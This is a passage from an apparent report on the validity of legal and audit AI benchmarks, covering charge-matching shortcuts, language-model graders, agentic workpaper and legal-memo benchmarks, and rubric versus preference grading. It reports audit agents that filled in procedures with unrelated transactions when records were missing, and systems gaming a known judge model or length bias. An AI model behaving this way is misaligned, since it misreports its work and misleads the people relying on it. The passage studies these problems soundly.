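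A defence lawyer in an injury case wants injury judgments, so a search system should use the charge. Whether the charge's influence on the score is irrelevant variance, in Messick's sense, depends on what the developer claims. The LeCaRDv2 score can support a claim that the system finds cases about the same offence, but a developer who says that it compares the facts of two cases as a lawyer would needs other evidence.

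#### What remains when the charge is the same

The researchers compared KELLER with keyword search on LeCaRDv2, first using all the candidates and then using only those with the same charge as the query. With all the candidates, KELLER led by 0.103 (0.878 against 0.775 in this part of the study). With same-charge candidates, its lead fell by about three quarters, to 0.026, with a confidence interval of 0.008 to 0.043. KELLER therefore does distinguish between cases with the same charge, but much of its lead over keyword search depends on having candidates with different charges.

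When 97% of the candidates are relevant, even a poor ranking scores well, so a better system can lead by only a little. The smaller figure also covers only 104 of the 160 queries. It therefore does not establish that three quarters of KELLER's ability is charge matching. On a stricter subset in which the candidates' grades differed, KELLER led by 0.038. Similar comparisons on LeCaRDv1 and CAIL2022 gave differences of +0.014 and −0.018, neither distinguishable from zero.

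Matching by charge also misses many cases that a lawyer might want. In LeCaRDv1, 42.3% of the relevant judgments share no charge with the query. In one example, a theft turns into a robbery because the thief uses violence to get away. A lawyer arguing that a client committed only theft would need to read robbery cases too, because the dispute is about which charge fits.

KELLER placed 65.9% of the relevant same-charge judgments in its top ten, but only 26.4% of the relevant judgments with other charges. Keyword search found 36.8% and 37.6%, respectively. Although KELLER had a much higher benchmark score, it was worse than keyword search at finding relevant judgments with other charges. The exact percentages are uncertain because a program extracted the charges from the judgments and sometimes treated two names for the same crime as different charges.

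#### Why the researchers do not accuse the systems

The charge rule shows that a system could get a high score by matching charges. It does not show that KELLER or any other system works that way, because two systems can produce similar rankings for different reasons. The researchers explicitly decline to claim that any system does.

One test checked whether the systems rely on the names of charges by replacing those names with a placeholder in the queries and judgments and ranking everything again. On LeCaRDv2, the scores of the five main systems changed by at most a third of a percentage point. The systems may still use the charge itself, since a description of a stabbing suggests the likely charge without naming it.

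Earlier training makes the systems even harder to interpret. KELLER and another system in the comparison were trained on LeCaRDv2, and the researchers could not rule out earlier exposure to the data for any of the main systems. They therefore limit their main claim to the benchmarks, where the rule needs no training.

The researchers also examined the earlier stage of search, in which a system picks candidate cases from the whole collection. Adding a list of cases with the predicted charge raised recall in the first 100 results from 56.0% to 58.5%, while adding cases with the wrong charges lowered it. The researchers treat the gain as further evidence that LeCaRDv2 favours charge matching, and do not claim to have improved legal search.

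### Who decides what is relevant

LeCaRDv2's assessors at least have guidelines on what to look for. In other collections, relevance depends more on who grades the documents and how. In *JURISTCU*, Fernandes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of 16,045 precedents from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, with 150 queries. They selected 15 documents for each query, had the language model GPT-4 grade them from 0 to 3, and asked one specialist to review the grades.

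According to the team's later paper on NormasTCU, the collection of the court's own rules, the specialist who reviewed the model's grades fully agreed with them. The team warns against giving this much weight, because a reviewer who sees a grade already filled in tends to accept it unless it is plainly wrong. The four NormasTCU auditors, who graded independently, were unanimous on only 54% of the query-document pairs, and they judged most of those pairs irrelevant. The two collections differ in their documents, queries and grading scales, so we can't compare the figures directly. Even so, agreement is much better evidence when graders can't see one another's grades than when a reviewer is shown a grade first.

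The choice of queries also affects the result. In JurisTCU, 50 queries come from real users, who typed three or four words on average. The researchers wrote the other 100 with the help of a language model, using summaries of the 50 most-read documents. Keyword search had an NDCG@10 of 0.275 on the real queries, but 0.511 on the synthetic keywords and 0.533 on the synthetic questions, which reuse words from the documents. The best semantic search, which compares meanings instead of exact words, scored 0.198 higher than keyword search on the real queries but only 0.076 higher on the synthetic questions. A court that tested search tools only on the synthetic questions would underestimate how much semantic search could help its users.

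#### Language models as judges

The auditors took about a month to grade NormasTCU by hand. Fernandes and colleagues tested whether language models could do the work by giving three of them the same 812 query-document pairs, with two different prompts. All three tended to grade too generously. GPT-5 mini, for instance, agreed on only about half of the 360 pairs that the auditors had unanimously called irrelevant.

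The researchers then ranked 15 search systems by their scores, once with the auditors' averaged grades and once with each model's grades. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. With 15 systems there are 105 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 means the rankings disagree on about five. The researchers treat two rankings as equivalent if their τ is 0.9 or higher.

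The models' grades gave a τ of 0.81 to 0.92 for NDCG@10 and 0.83 to 0.94 for mean reciprocal rank. No model's τ reached 0.9 for precision or recall in the top ten. Each query has only about six or seven relevant documents, so one wrong grade can change recall considerably. That would matter for work such as document review in litigation, where recall is a central measure.

Some of the models did better than single auditors. One auditor's grades produced a τ of 0.54 for NDCG@10, although that auditor had left 99 pairs ungraded. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because eight of the 15 systems were versions of the same keyword search. It also covered only the order of the systems, so a firm choosing between two search tools might use a model's grades to pick the better one, but could not use them to find out how many relevant rules that tool misses.

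#### The person who needed the answer

All these comparisons treat the auditors' grades as correct. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "gold" for assessments by someone who knows the subject and had the information need behind the query. The Brazilian auditors knew the subject, but the queries came from other people's searches, so when a model disagrees with the auditors, we cannot tell which is closer to what the original user wanted.

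Even gold assessments contain some error. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which assessors who saw two nearly identical documents for the same query judged them the same way only 76% to 85% of the time.

A search system can also gain an unfair advantage when it contains the same model that judges it. In a 2024 evaluation organised by TREC, a long-running series of public tests of search systems, two researchers knew which language-model tool would do the grading. They used it to reorder their own results, and their system scored well. A legal search product could gain the same advantage if its vendor built it on the model that graded the benchmark.

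### A relevant authority may not support the claim

Even if everyone agreed on relevance, a lawyer would still have to check whether a document supports the proposition it is cited for. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A system could answer yes and cite the federal rule that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. The rule is real and concerns appeal deadlines, so a retrieval benchmark would probably count it as relevant. But the next provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so someone who reads the answer on day 40 may abandon an appeal they could still file.

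Taranukhin and Shwartz call the missing relationship legal warrant and write it as W(c, a, k), where c is a claim, a is an authority and k is the legal context, such as the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. An authority warrants a claim if it meets five conditions:

- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies in that context.
- It is current on the date in question.
- It has the legal status that the system gives it, so that a dissenting opinion, for example, does not appear as binding law.

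A relevance grade depends only on the query and the document. A ranked list contains no claim for its documents to support or contradict. Suppose a tenant's lawyer wants to argue that a landlord must always give notice, and the search finds a binding decision that allows entry without notice when a pipe bursts. The decision contradicts the argument, but it deserves the highest relevance grade because the lawyer has to deal with it. A system that finds the decision gets full marks for retrieval, even if it then cites the decision for the opposite of what the court held.

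Taranukhin and Shwartz propose labelling each important claim in an answer separately. The labels cover direct, inferential and partial support, contradiction, and sources that do not address the point, do not apply to the facts (like the 30-day rule in the appeal example) or leave the law unsettled. Judging whether the system should have answered, asked for more facts or warned the user is a separate step. A system that avoids every mistake by refusing to discuss deadlines would fail that step.

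They predict that such labels will expose errors that checks on citations and relevance miss, but they have not yet tested this on a real system. For their pilot, they wrote 18 short answers to six prompts and labelled 42 pairs of claims and authorities. They made the prompts difficult on purpose and gave the flawed answers real, on-topic sources, so the pilot shows how the labels work, but not how often commercial products make such errors. A larger test would be expensive because they want an expert to confirm any label that a language model proposes for a high-risk claim.

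### Whether better rankings help users

Lawyers search in order to do other work, so a better ranking is valuable only if it helps with that work. Researchers outside law have studied this for decades. In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) found a way of weighting search terms that raised mean average precision, a score that increases as relevant documents move up the list, from 0.27 to 0.32 in automated tests. They then had 24 people use the old and new systems on six search tasks. The number of relevant documents people saved did not differ significantly between the two systems.

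The experiment had so few people and tasks that it could have missed a modest benefit. The users may also have made up for the weaker ranking by reading further down the list or trying other search terms, as a diligent lawyer would.

Later research is mixed. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which mean average precision did not correlate with how long people took or how many relevant documents they found, but they also report that common ranking scores have broadly agreed with users' ratings in laboratory studies. These findings are compatible because people can be satisfied with a wrong answer. A lawyer who finds three helpful cases in a minute may rate the search highly without knowing that it missed the decision that binds the court.

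A poor benchmark can also mislead developers about what to build. Links between pages are extremely useful for web search, but several teams that tested them in early TREC web search experiments concluded that they did not help or even made results worse. The test's tasks and definition of relevance did not resemble what people did on the web. The same could happen in law if a benchmark's grades ignore which court decided a case. A developer who adds that information may see no improvement and drop a feature that lawyers need.

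Thomas and colleagues recommend checking an evaluation by making a system worse on purpose. A legal benchmark builder could take a good list of results, replace the controlling precedent with a similar decision from another state, and recalculate the score. If the score hardly changes, the benchmark is not measuring whether a system finds the law the court must follow.

#### Similar sentences and useful analogies

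*What the Scores Miss* (2026) provides a small legal example, a drafting tool for British judges that searches about 4,000 judgments of the UK Supreme Court and Upper Tribunal. When a judge asks for suggestions, the tool takes the last 100 characters of the draft and finds similar sentences in earlier judgments. It never writes new text, so it cannot invent a case.

The researchers built four versions of the search and tested each on eight passages, with ten suggestions per passage. They graded each suggestion on how well it worked as a legal analogy, using criteria developed with an expert in Irish and UK law, who then corrected the grades. The version with the highest average similarity score, 0.669, came second in the expert's ranking, behind one with 0.654. The other two versions came third and fourth in both rankings, so the average score was a reasonable guide to which version was better.

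The similarity score was a poor guide to individual suggestions. Those that scored at least 0.85 often repeated the draft almost word for word. A judge who writes a well-known sentence from a leading case may get back ten judgments that quote it. It is useful to know that courts treat the sentence as authoritative, but the ten judgments are not independent examples of how to reason about the facts. The judge might even take the list as a sign that courts agree more than they do.

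The researchers suggest that such tools should flag near-copies. They planned a study of whether judges and law clerks notice the difference, but had not yet run it. Similarity is the tool's own measure of closeness, whereas NDCG relies on relevance grades. The result is therefore a warning about confidence scores in legal search products, but it isn't evidence of how well NDCG predicts what a judge needs.

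### How tests of validity can go wrong

A partial-input test covers only the shortcuts someone thought to try. The charge rule recovers less of the gap on CAIL2022 than on LeCaRDv2, but this does not show that the rest of the gap reflects legal reasoning. Another feature, such as the court that issued the judgment, might explain some of the remainder.

The verdict can also depend on choices made during the analysis. The Chinese study classified CAIL2022 as failing its test partly because the closure was 77.4%, below the threshold of 80%. The researchers disclose that they set this threshold after they began analysing the results, and they treat the classification only as a description. When they gave every charge equal weight in another check, one system overtook another for third place. That order reversed when they left out charges with fewer than three queries.

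Software errors are harder for a reader to detect. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe mistakes in their own audit of five AI safety benchmarks. They edited test items in ways that either should or should not affect a model's answers, and measured the change in scores. Several errors produced believable but false results:

- One edit changed the labels on multiple-choice answers, but the scoring program built its prompts separately and never used the new labels. On two benchmarks, the model therefore saw exactly the same text every time, which would have made its score look stable.
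- A program that extracted answers from a model's text could read only 44% of them and marked the rest wrong. When an edit changed the model's style of writing, the score moved because the program could read more or fewer of the answers.
- On a test of social bias, one model scored 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness. The software had recorded the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the score meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype.

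Li and colleagues introduced one error while fixing another. Their new scoring method looked for two possible answers among the 50 most likely next words. When neither was there, which happened often, the program chose the same default answer, so the measured effect of some edits was exactly zero. They noticed the error only because they inspected the underlying probabilities.

Their evidence comes from two fairly small models and no legal benchmarks, so it cannot show how common such errors are. But the charge-masking test in the Chinese study ran the same risk. KELLER stores charges in a separate data structure, so masking only the text would have left those charges in place. The researchers masked that structure separately and kept KELLER out of the main comparison. The ordinary masking changed the score of even the simple keyword search on CAIL2022, which is some evidence that it worked.

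Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every error they find, including the false result it produced, how it was fixed and how the score changed. Other researchers could then check for the same errors, though the log would not prove that an audit is error-free.

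## Benchmarks that grade whole pieces of legal and audit work

In 2026 several teams published benchmarks that grade finished pieces of work, such as a memo or a completed spreadsheet. The system receives an assignment and a folder of documents. It works as an agent, opening files, running calculations and choosing its own next step until the work is finished. The researchers then check the result against a rubric, a list of criteria.

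These tasks resemble the job more closely than ranking or labelling does, so predicting job performance from them requires less extrapolation. But the same document can score high or low depending on how the benchmark builder combines the criteria, and experts may disagree about whether the document meets them.

### Filling in an auditor's workpapers

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record what they checked, the evidence they found and their conclusions. Its 90 tasks come from audits of six invented companies in manufacturing and staffing. In 45 tasks the agent completes a blank workpaper, and in the other 45 it corrects one that a model has completed. Each audit comes with an average of 179 files, including ledgers, invoices and letters from banks.

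Real audit files are confidential, so the researchers, most of whom worked at a company called Modus Audit, wrote a program that generates companies from about 250 linked variables. For example, the program draws a company's revenue and its ratio of payroll to revenue, then multiplies them to get the payroll. This keeps the figures consistent from one document to the next. Some of the typical values come from past audits. To protect those clients, the team added random noise that satisfies a rule called differential privacy:

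Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are two collections of audits that differ by one audit, M is the noisy calculation, and S is any set of possible results. With the team's ε of 3.65, including a particular audit can multiply the chance of a result by at most about 38, apart from a tiny allowance δ. This limit is loose, but it let the team publish a whole benchmark that outsiders can inspect without publishing any client's records.

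The tasks represent a junior auditor's fieldwork. Someone more senior has already made the main decisions, and the folder contains the results: the audit plan, the assessed risks, a memo on materiality and a list of the items to test. The template specifies the procedures. In the receivables example, it is as if a colleague had already chosen the customers, written to them and filed their replies.

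Each workpaper has about ten scored checks and passes only if it meets every one that applies. A program checks the cells it can locate, and a language model judges tables that auditors could validly complete in several ways. A senior auditor reviewed the answers and rubrics, but Huang and colleagues report no figures for how often auditors agreed. They also warn that a workpaper can pass with errors that the rubric does not cover.

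They ran 11 models eight times on each of the 45 completion tasks. These are five of the results:

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks passed on one attempt | Tasks passed on all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.84% | 69.17% | 44.44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.81% | 65.83% | 31.11% |
| Grok 4.6 | 91.12% | 47.22% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.95% | 43.61% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.01% | 28.89% | 0% |

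All 11 models met more than 85% of the criteria, with Kimi K3 meeting the smallest share. The models' ranking depends partly on how long they were allowed to reason. Most, including Opus 5.5, ran at a medium setting. GPT-6 Astra passed 71.11% of tasks at its maximum setting, which cost $8.27 an attempt instead of $2.96.

### From single checks to whole workpapers

A model can meet nearly all the criteria and still fail many workpapers. If a workpaper has ten criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, then:

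0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

It would pass only 60% of workpapers. The same calculation with Opus 5.5's 95.84% gives 65%, close to the 69.17% that Huang and colleagues observed. The observed figure is probably a little higher because mistakes tend to fall in the same workpapers.

Repeating the attempts gives a different kind of information. If every task had the same independent 69.17% chance of success, all eight attempts would succeed only about 5% of the time:

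0.6917⁸ ≈ 0.05

Opus 5.5 passed 20 of the 45 tasks (44.44%) every time, never passed 6, and passed the remaining 19 on about 59% of attempts, so its success is concentrated in particular tasks. An audit firm could rely on the model much more for the first 20 than its average pass rate would justify, if the firm could tell in advance which tasks they were.

The type of workpaper is a useful guide:

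| Workpaper | Average pass rate, all 11 models | Auditors' estimate of the time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of journal entries | 94.5% | 2–4 hours |
| Accounts payable | 68.2% | 4–6 hours |
| Cash | 56.1% | 3–5 hours |
| Fixed assets | 54.2% | 2–4 hours |
| Debt | 52.1% | 3–5 hours |
| Risky journal entries | 16.9% | 6–10 hours |
| Revenue | 7.6% | 8–12 hours |
| Accounts receivable | 4.2% | 6–10 hours |

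The models did worst on the three workpapers that take auditors longest. A firm that gave the agent its receivables work because of the 69% score would make the same mistake as a law firm that pooled the two kinds of request in Reynolds's Ontario example.

Auditors examined the failures. Some agents matched receivables to a report of cash receipts that the client had prepared, even though the folder contained a bank statement. A company that invented a customer could have invented the report too. Others opened the most obvious document, did not find what they needed and concluded that the information was unavailable, although a fuller record was in another file. Some agents also completed procedures when the necessary information was missing. One agent had no records for a procedure on events after the year-end, so it documented transactions from during the year. An auditor should leave such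 an item open and ask for the records.

Having a second model check the work helped. Of the 45 completed workpapers in the review tasks, 13 passed before review and 28 passed after Opus 5.5 corrected them. The other nine reviewing models raised the number to between 15 and 21. Some workpapers got worse after review.

The agents took a median of 7 to 12 minutes per workpaper, depending on its type. The auditors' estimates leave out senior review and corrections, so the difference between those estimates and the agents' times is not the time a firm would save. Huang and colleagues noticed that agents explained at length how they reached an answer but did not make clear what the evidence showed. The rubric does not score clarity, although a confusing workpaper takes longer to review.

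The study has no pass rate for human auditors, so we can't tell whether 69% is better or worse than a junior auditor's first draft. Huang and colleagues believe scores on their benchmark correlate with performance in real audits, but they do not test this. They limit their claims to the tasks they ran and conclude that auditors still need to review the work.

### A tax investigation with an exact answer

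Opus 5.5 did much better on a different job. *kw-bench* (Salapa, 2026) describes a benchmark based on cases that tax and forensic specialists had worked on. In its main task, a fictional German bicycle maker learns that the tax office will examine five years of its value added tax (VAT). The head of tax emails to ask what the company owes, so that it can decide whether to correct its returns before the examination.

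The problem concerns goods that companies sell twice but ship once. The bicycle maker sells to a sister company in Austria, which sells to a customer in Poland, and the bicycles ship directly from Germany to Poland. Under EU law, only one of the two sales can be exempt from VAT as the cross-border supply. Which one depends on who arranges the transport and which VAT number the middle company uses. The agent has to reconstruct 1,432 of these chains from data exported from three generations of accounting software, each of which linked invoices differently.

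Salapa planted four errors in the company's tax returns. The largest began in April 2024, when new software treated both sales in a chain as exempt. In another, the company declared 11 invoices twice while changing systems, so it overpaid for that month. The data also contain 717 documents that look like parts of a chain but are not, and the grading program takes off marks for false claims. This avoids a weakness of audit benchmarks that contain only errors. The correct answer is €3,093,692.38 of additional VAT.

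Salapa ran Opus 5.5 in two harnesses, which are programs that let a model run code and handle files. The model found the total to the cent both times and scored 0.9986 and 1.000 out of 1. The runs took 22 and 25 minutes and cost less than $6 each. The model also produced the reconciliation, the corrections to 110 tax returns, a memo and a tool for classifying future sales. The specialists say a real case like this takes a team weeks, though no human team has attempted Salapa's version.

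A cheaper model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0.54 and 0.53 in two harnesses and zero in two others. To interpret such scores, Salapa also calculated what simple strategies would score, much as researchers do in partial-input tests. Accepting the returns as filed scores 0.27, and flagging everything scores 0.20. Applying the right tax rules but ignoring the changes of software, which is a serious flaw, scores 0.45, only slightly less than the run that scored 0.53. That run's memo put the extra tax at €2.07 million, a third too low, and it proposed amending 133 returns but got none of them right. It earned most of its marks by sorting documents correctly and using the company's templates.

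A likely reason Opus 5.5 did so much better here is that the company's adviser settles every rule in advance in a memo, and the agent is told by email to apply the rules exactly as written. The correct answer can then be calculated, even when the data are messy. Salapa's own solution is about 700 lines of code and runs in half a minute. In the workpapers, by contrast, agents often misjudged which evidence to trust or when to leave an item open. The amount of reasoning does not explain the difference, because Opus 5.5 ran at medium effort in both benchmarks.

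kw-bench also provides much less evidence, since Salapa ran one task once in each harness. Opus 5.5 passes 44% of the tasks in FinancialAuditBench every time, so a test on one randomly chosen task would have a 44% chance of using one of those. Salapa also built one of the two harnesses used with Opus 5.5, although the perfect score came from the other, Anthropic's Claude Code.

Even benchmarks of whole jobs favour questions that someone can settle, as LegalBench does. Salapa rejected another real case, in which a client wanted to know why certain accounts had turned positive, because there was nothing to test an explanation against. The specialists thought a model's first answer would be as valid as its fifteenth. Huang and colleagues similarly grade only the parts of a workpaper with well-defined answers. Auditors, however, also have to decide what to do about balances that nobody can explain.

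### Assignments from a law-firm partner

The nearest legal equivalent is the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) from Harvey, a legal AI company. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, with more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. Harvey has released the code and some of the tasks, according to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026).

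Each task imitates a partner's request to a junior lawyer. The instructions average 50 words, and the agent has to work out from the client's file what they require. In one example, a company plans to buy a software business for $458 million. Some of the software business's contracts give the other party rights if the business changes hands, such as the right to end an exclusive licence. The agent receives a folder with eight important contracts and other documents that may or may not matter. It has to find the clauses that grant these rights, assess how much they threaten the deal, and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

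The rubric for that memo has 57 criteria covering nine planted issues. Some criteria are simple, such as whether the memo reports that a particular licence would lose its exclusivity. Others require the agent to add up the financial exposure across contracts or reconcile different definitions of a change of control. A language model can grade the memo against the criteria, and the agent passes only if the memo meets all of them.

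Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight out of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price or come to light after the deal has closed. This is a good reason to distrust partial credit. But the rubrics also cover severity ratings and formatting, and a wrong heading fails the whole task, just as a missed contract does.

Strict grading also magnifies mistakes in the rubric. Suppose an agent writes a perfect memo, but for each of the 60 criteria there is an independent 1% chance that the grader wrongly marks it as failed. The memo would pass only 55% of the time:

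0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

Grupen and colleagues do not give a pass rate for experienced lawyers under the same graders, so readers cannot tell how close to 100% a good memo could get.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, publishes current LAB scores. It also runs the LegalBench tasks collected by Guha and colleagues, with the latest results dated October 13, 2026:

| Model | LAB criteria met | LAB tasks passed | LegalBench accuracy |
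|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 88.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% | Not listed |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% | Not listed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | Not listed |

Claude Fable 5 leads on LegalBench with 88.56%. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria on LAB. If each task had 60 independent criteria, that would produce a pass rate of only about 10%. Its actual pass rate is higher, so its failures also seem to cluster in particular tasks. Which areas of law look easiest depends on whether the benchmark counts tasks passed or criteria met. Averaged over models, the pass rate was highest in energy and natural resources (30.5%), but the share of criteria met was highest in intellectual property and in company mergers (94.8% each).

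Scores from different evaluators are hard to compare, even when both call their benchmark LAB. When Artificial Analysis, another evaluation company, launched its own version, Claude Fable 5 led by passing 14.2% of tasks. Its current version gives a task zero if the work contains any material hallucination, and the company says the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The gap between 14.2% and Vals AI's 27.1% is therefore weak evidence of how much models have improved.

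### What a lower score on a stricter test shows

LegalBench could be a sound measure of short legal tasks even though the scores are 88% on LegalBench and 27% on LAB. Gemini 4 Argon's two LAB scores, 96.3% and 27.1%, describe the same pieces of work, so the gap between them comes entirely from the scoring rule. Similarly, a pupil who spells 95% of words correctly will write only about 60% of ten-word sentences without a mistake. The 88% on LegalBench is therefore not the share of legal assignments that a model completes.

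An evaluator could check whether LegalBench can substitute for the longer LAB tasks by running many models on both benchmarks and comparing the rankings. If models that score higher on LegalBench also pass more LAB tasks, LegalBench is useful for choosing which models to test further, even if the percentages are very different. Gemini 4 Argon scores higher than Wonder Full on both benchmarks, but two models are far too few to establish a pattern.

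The published scores do allow a comparison between LegalBench and FinancialAuditBench, because eight models took both. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 58) ÷ (8 × 63) ≈ 0.31

The eight models' rankings on LegalBench and on the audit tasks are weakly correlated. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, is second on LegalBench and last on the audit tasks. With eight models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. The models' LegalBench scores are also within about five points of each other, which leaves little room for a clear ranking.

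A legal test should correlate more strongly with other legal work than with audit work, so a weak correlation with audit work is not a defect. But if LegalBench also correlated only weakly with LAB, law firms would have little reason to use it to choose an agent. Running more models on all three benchmarks under the same settings could show how strongly LegalBench and LAB correlate.

### Requests that nobody has tidied up

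Even LAB's 50-word instructions come from someone who knows what to ask. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal benchmarks test models on questions that experts have already prepared by putting the facts in order, removing the irrelevant ones and identifying the legal issue. Lou and Shin regard this preparation as a large part of what makes a good lawyer, so they think benchmark scores show how models perform at their best.

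Lou and Shin are concerned about people who have no lawyer. In about three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts, at least one side represents itself. In a survey, federal judges and court clerks reported that these litigants often leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. Lou and Shin also cite an experiment in which lay people and lawyers wrote up claims from the same facts. Retired judges rated the lay versions lower overall, without knowing who had written each one. If the tenant in Tennessee writes three pages about her landlord's rudeness and never mentions the lease, a model needs to detect the omission.

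Lou and Shin also suggest that better benchmark scores could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers. They cite research in which training models to reason made them about 24% worse at declining to answer when a question lacked necessary information. The worry about a widening gap is reasonable, but they have not measured whether it is happening in law.

Lou and Shin's experiment is much narrower than their argument. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exam questions, and gave them to three small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. In one test they added a typing error to every second, third or fourth word. In others they surrounded the questions with descriptions of beautiful scenery or scattered those descriptions between the sentences. Accuracy generally fell, by different amounts for different models, and the models' ranking changed.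 They present this as a demonstration and draw no firm conclusions from it.

The changes were also unrealistic, since few people make a mistake in every fourth word or break off to describe a sunset. More importantly, the changed requests still contained every fact needed for the answer, whereas the argument depends mainly on facts that people omit or misunderstand. A better test would give the same legal problem to lawyers and to members of the public, have each group write to the model in their own words, and compare the advice. It would also give the model credit for asking a good question, which Lou and Shin's scoring did not.

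### Rubrics or preferences

A memo has no single correct answer, so most benchmark builders grade it with a rubric, as in LAB and in PLawBench, another 2026 benchmark of practical legal work. The alternative is to show a lawyer two memos and ask which is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 30 tasks from an older Harvey collection. The tasks include litigation and business work, such as answering an opponent's arguments or revising a clause in a client's favour.

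To compare the methods on memos of known quality, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions, which differed in aspects such as precision and depth of analysis. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either graded three versions with the rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

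| | Rubrics | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Individual comparisons that favoured the better version | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended order after combining lawyers' judgements | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Individual lawyers' preferences were right only about two-thirds of the time, but combining them nearly always put the quality levels in the right order. Lawyers made about 17 judgements per task for each pair of quality levels. If 17 people each have an independent 66.9% chance of being right, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Combining rubric scores helps less when versions of different quality get the same score on individual criteria, as they did in about three-quarters of Yang and colleagues' comparisons.

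However, the better memo was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. The researchers therefore regenerated the weaker memo in 300 pairs to make it the longer one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge those pairs again. The lawyers had originally chosen the better memo in 70.3% of these pairs, but chose it in only 43.7% after the change.

Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length with a simple model. Q is the advantage that comes from everything except length, and L is the advantage from being longer:

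Before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

After: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = 0.133, and adding them gives Q = 0.070. About two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. If the two memos were equally long, the model predicts that lawyers would choose the better one 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. These figures come from different sets of comparisons, and nobody repeated the rubric grading with the lengths reversed, so we don't know whether preferences would still outperform rubrics.

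Length may also be part of quality, since a careful memo explains more exceptions, and a weaker memo may really have improved when the model wrote more. Still, anyone who uses preferences to choose a legal AI system should control for length, or developers will find that the easiest way to win is to make their systems write more. The study tested only one set of rubrics, which awarded points and deducted penalties, so it does not establish that LAB's pass-or-fail criteria have the same weakness.

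Preferences are also hard for outsiders to check. If a memo loses marks on a rubric for missing the exclusivity clause, anyone can open the memo and look. A developer can fix that error, and a lawyer can object that the clause did not matter. A preference records only that one lawyer liked memo A more than memo B. Combining hundreds of preferences into a ranking makes the result more stable but the reasons even harder to see. A ranking also has no fixed standard, so the better of two memos may still give the wrong deadline.

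For these reasons, rubrics come closer to being auditable proxies, even if they miss some of what experienced lawyers value. Each method could also be used to correct the other. If lawyers repeatedly prefer memos that a rubric scores lower, and length does not explain the preference, the rubric's author can ask them why and add the missing criteria. Yang and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers can test new rubrics against the same preferences.

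The problem remains when language models do the grading. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's preferences also recovered the intended order better than its rubric scores. But its rankings correlated only weakly with the lawyers' rankings, at 0.200 for rubrics and 0.375 for preferences. An evaluator who replaces lawyers with a model therefore needs to show that the model agrees with lawyers on the kind of work being graded.

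### The context that is back, and the context still missing

Compared with ranking and labelling tests, these benchmarks restore a good deal of the work:

| Part of the job | FinancialAuditBench | VAT task in kw-bench | LAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant material | Left to the agent | Left to the agent | Left to the agent |
| Deciding what might be wrong | Supplied in the audit plan | Partly left to the agent | Left to the agent |
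| Choosing the method | Supplied in the template | Left to the agent, though a memo gives the tax rules | Left to the agent |
| Dealing with inconsistent records | Present, but the rubric skips affected parts | A central part of the task | Included, such as conflicting definitions |
| Asking for more information | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible, as the file is closed |
| Writing up a conclusion | For one workpaper | A memo with a recommendation | A memo or other document |
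| Answering for it | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The clearest gap is still that the agent cannot ask anyone for anything. Huang and colleagues avoid penalising agents for missing information that isn't in the folder, which is fair, and they suggest adding exchanges with clients.

A small version of this test would be easy to build. The researchers could remove one bank statement from a folder and give credit only to an agent that leaves the item open and identifies the missing document. They could then supply the statement, with a balance that contradicts the ledger, and check whether the agent changes its conclusion.

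## Retrieval measures accepted by courts in litigation document review

In American lawsuits, lawyers have long used precision and recall to support work that they then sign and must answer for, whereas nobody has to answer for results on the benchmarks described so far. Before trial, each side can demand documents from the other in a process called discovery. A company may have to search millions of emails, hand over those that are responsive (relevant to the request) and withhold any that are privileged, such as confidential letters to its lawyers. The job resembles a retrieval task, but without an answer key for the company's emails.

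### What the lawyer signs

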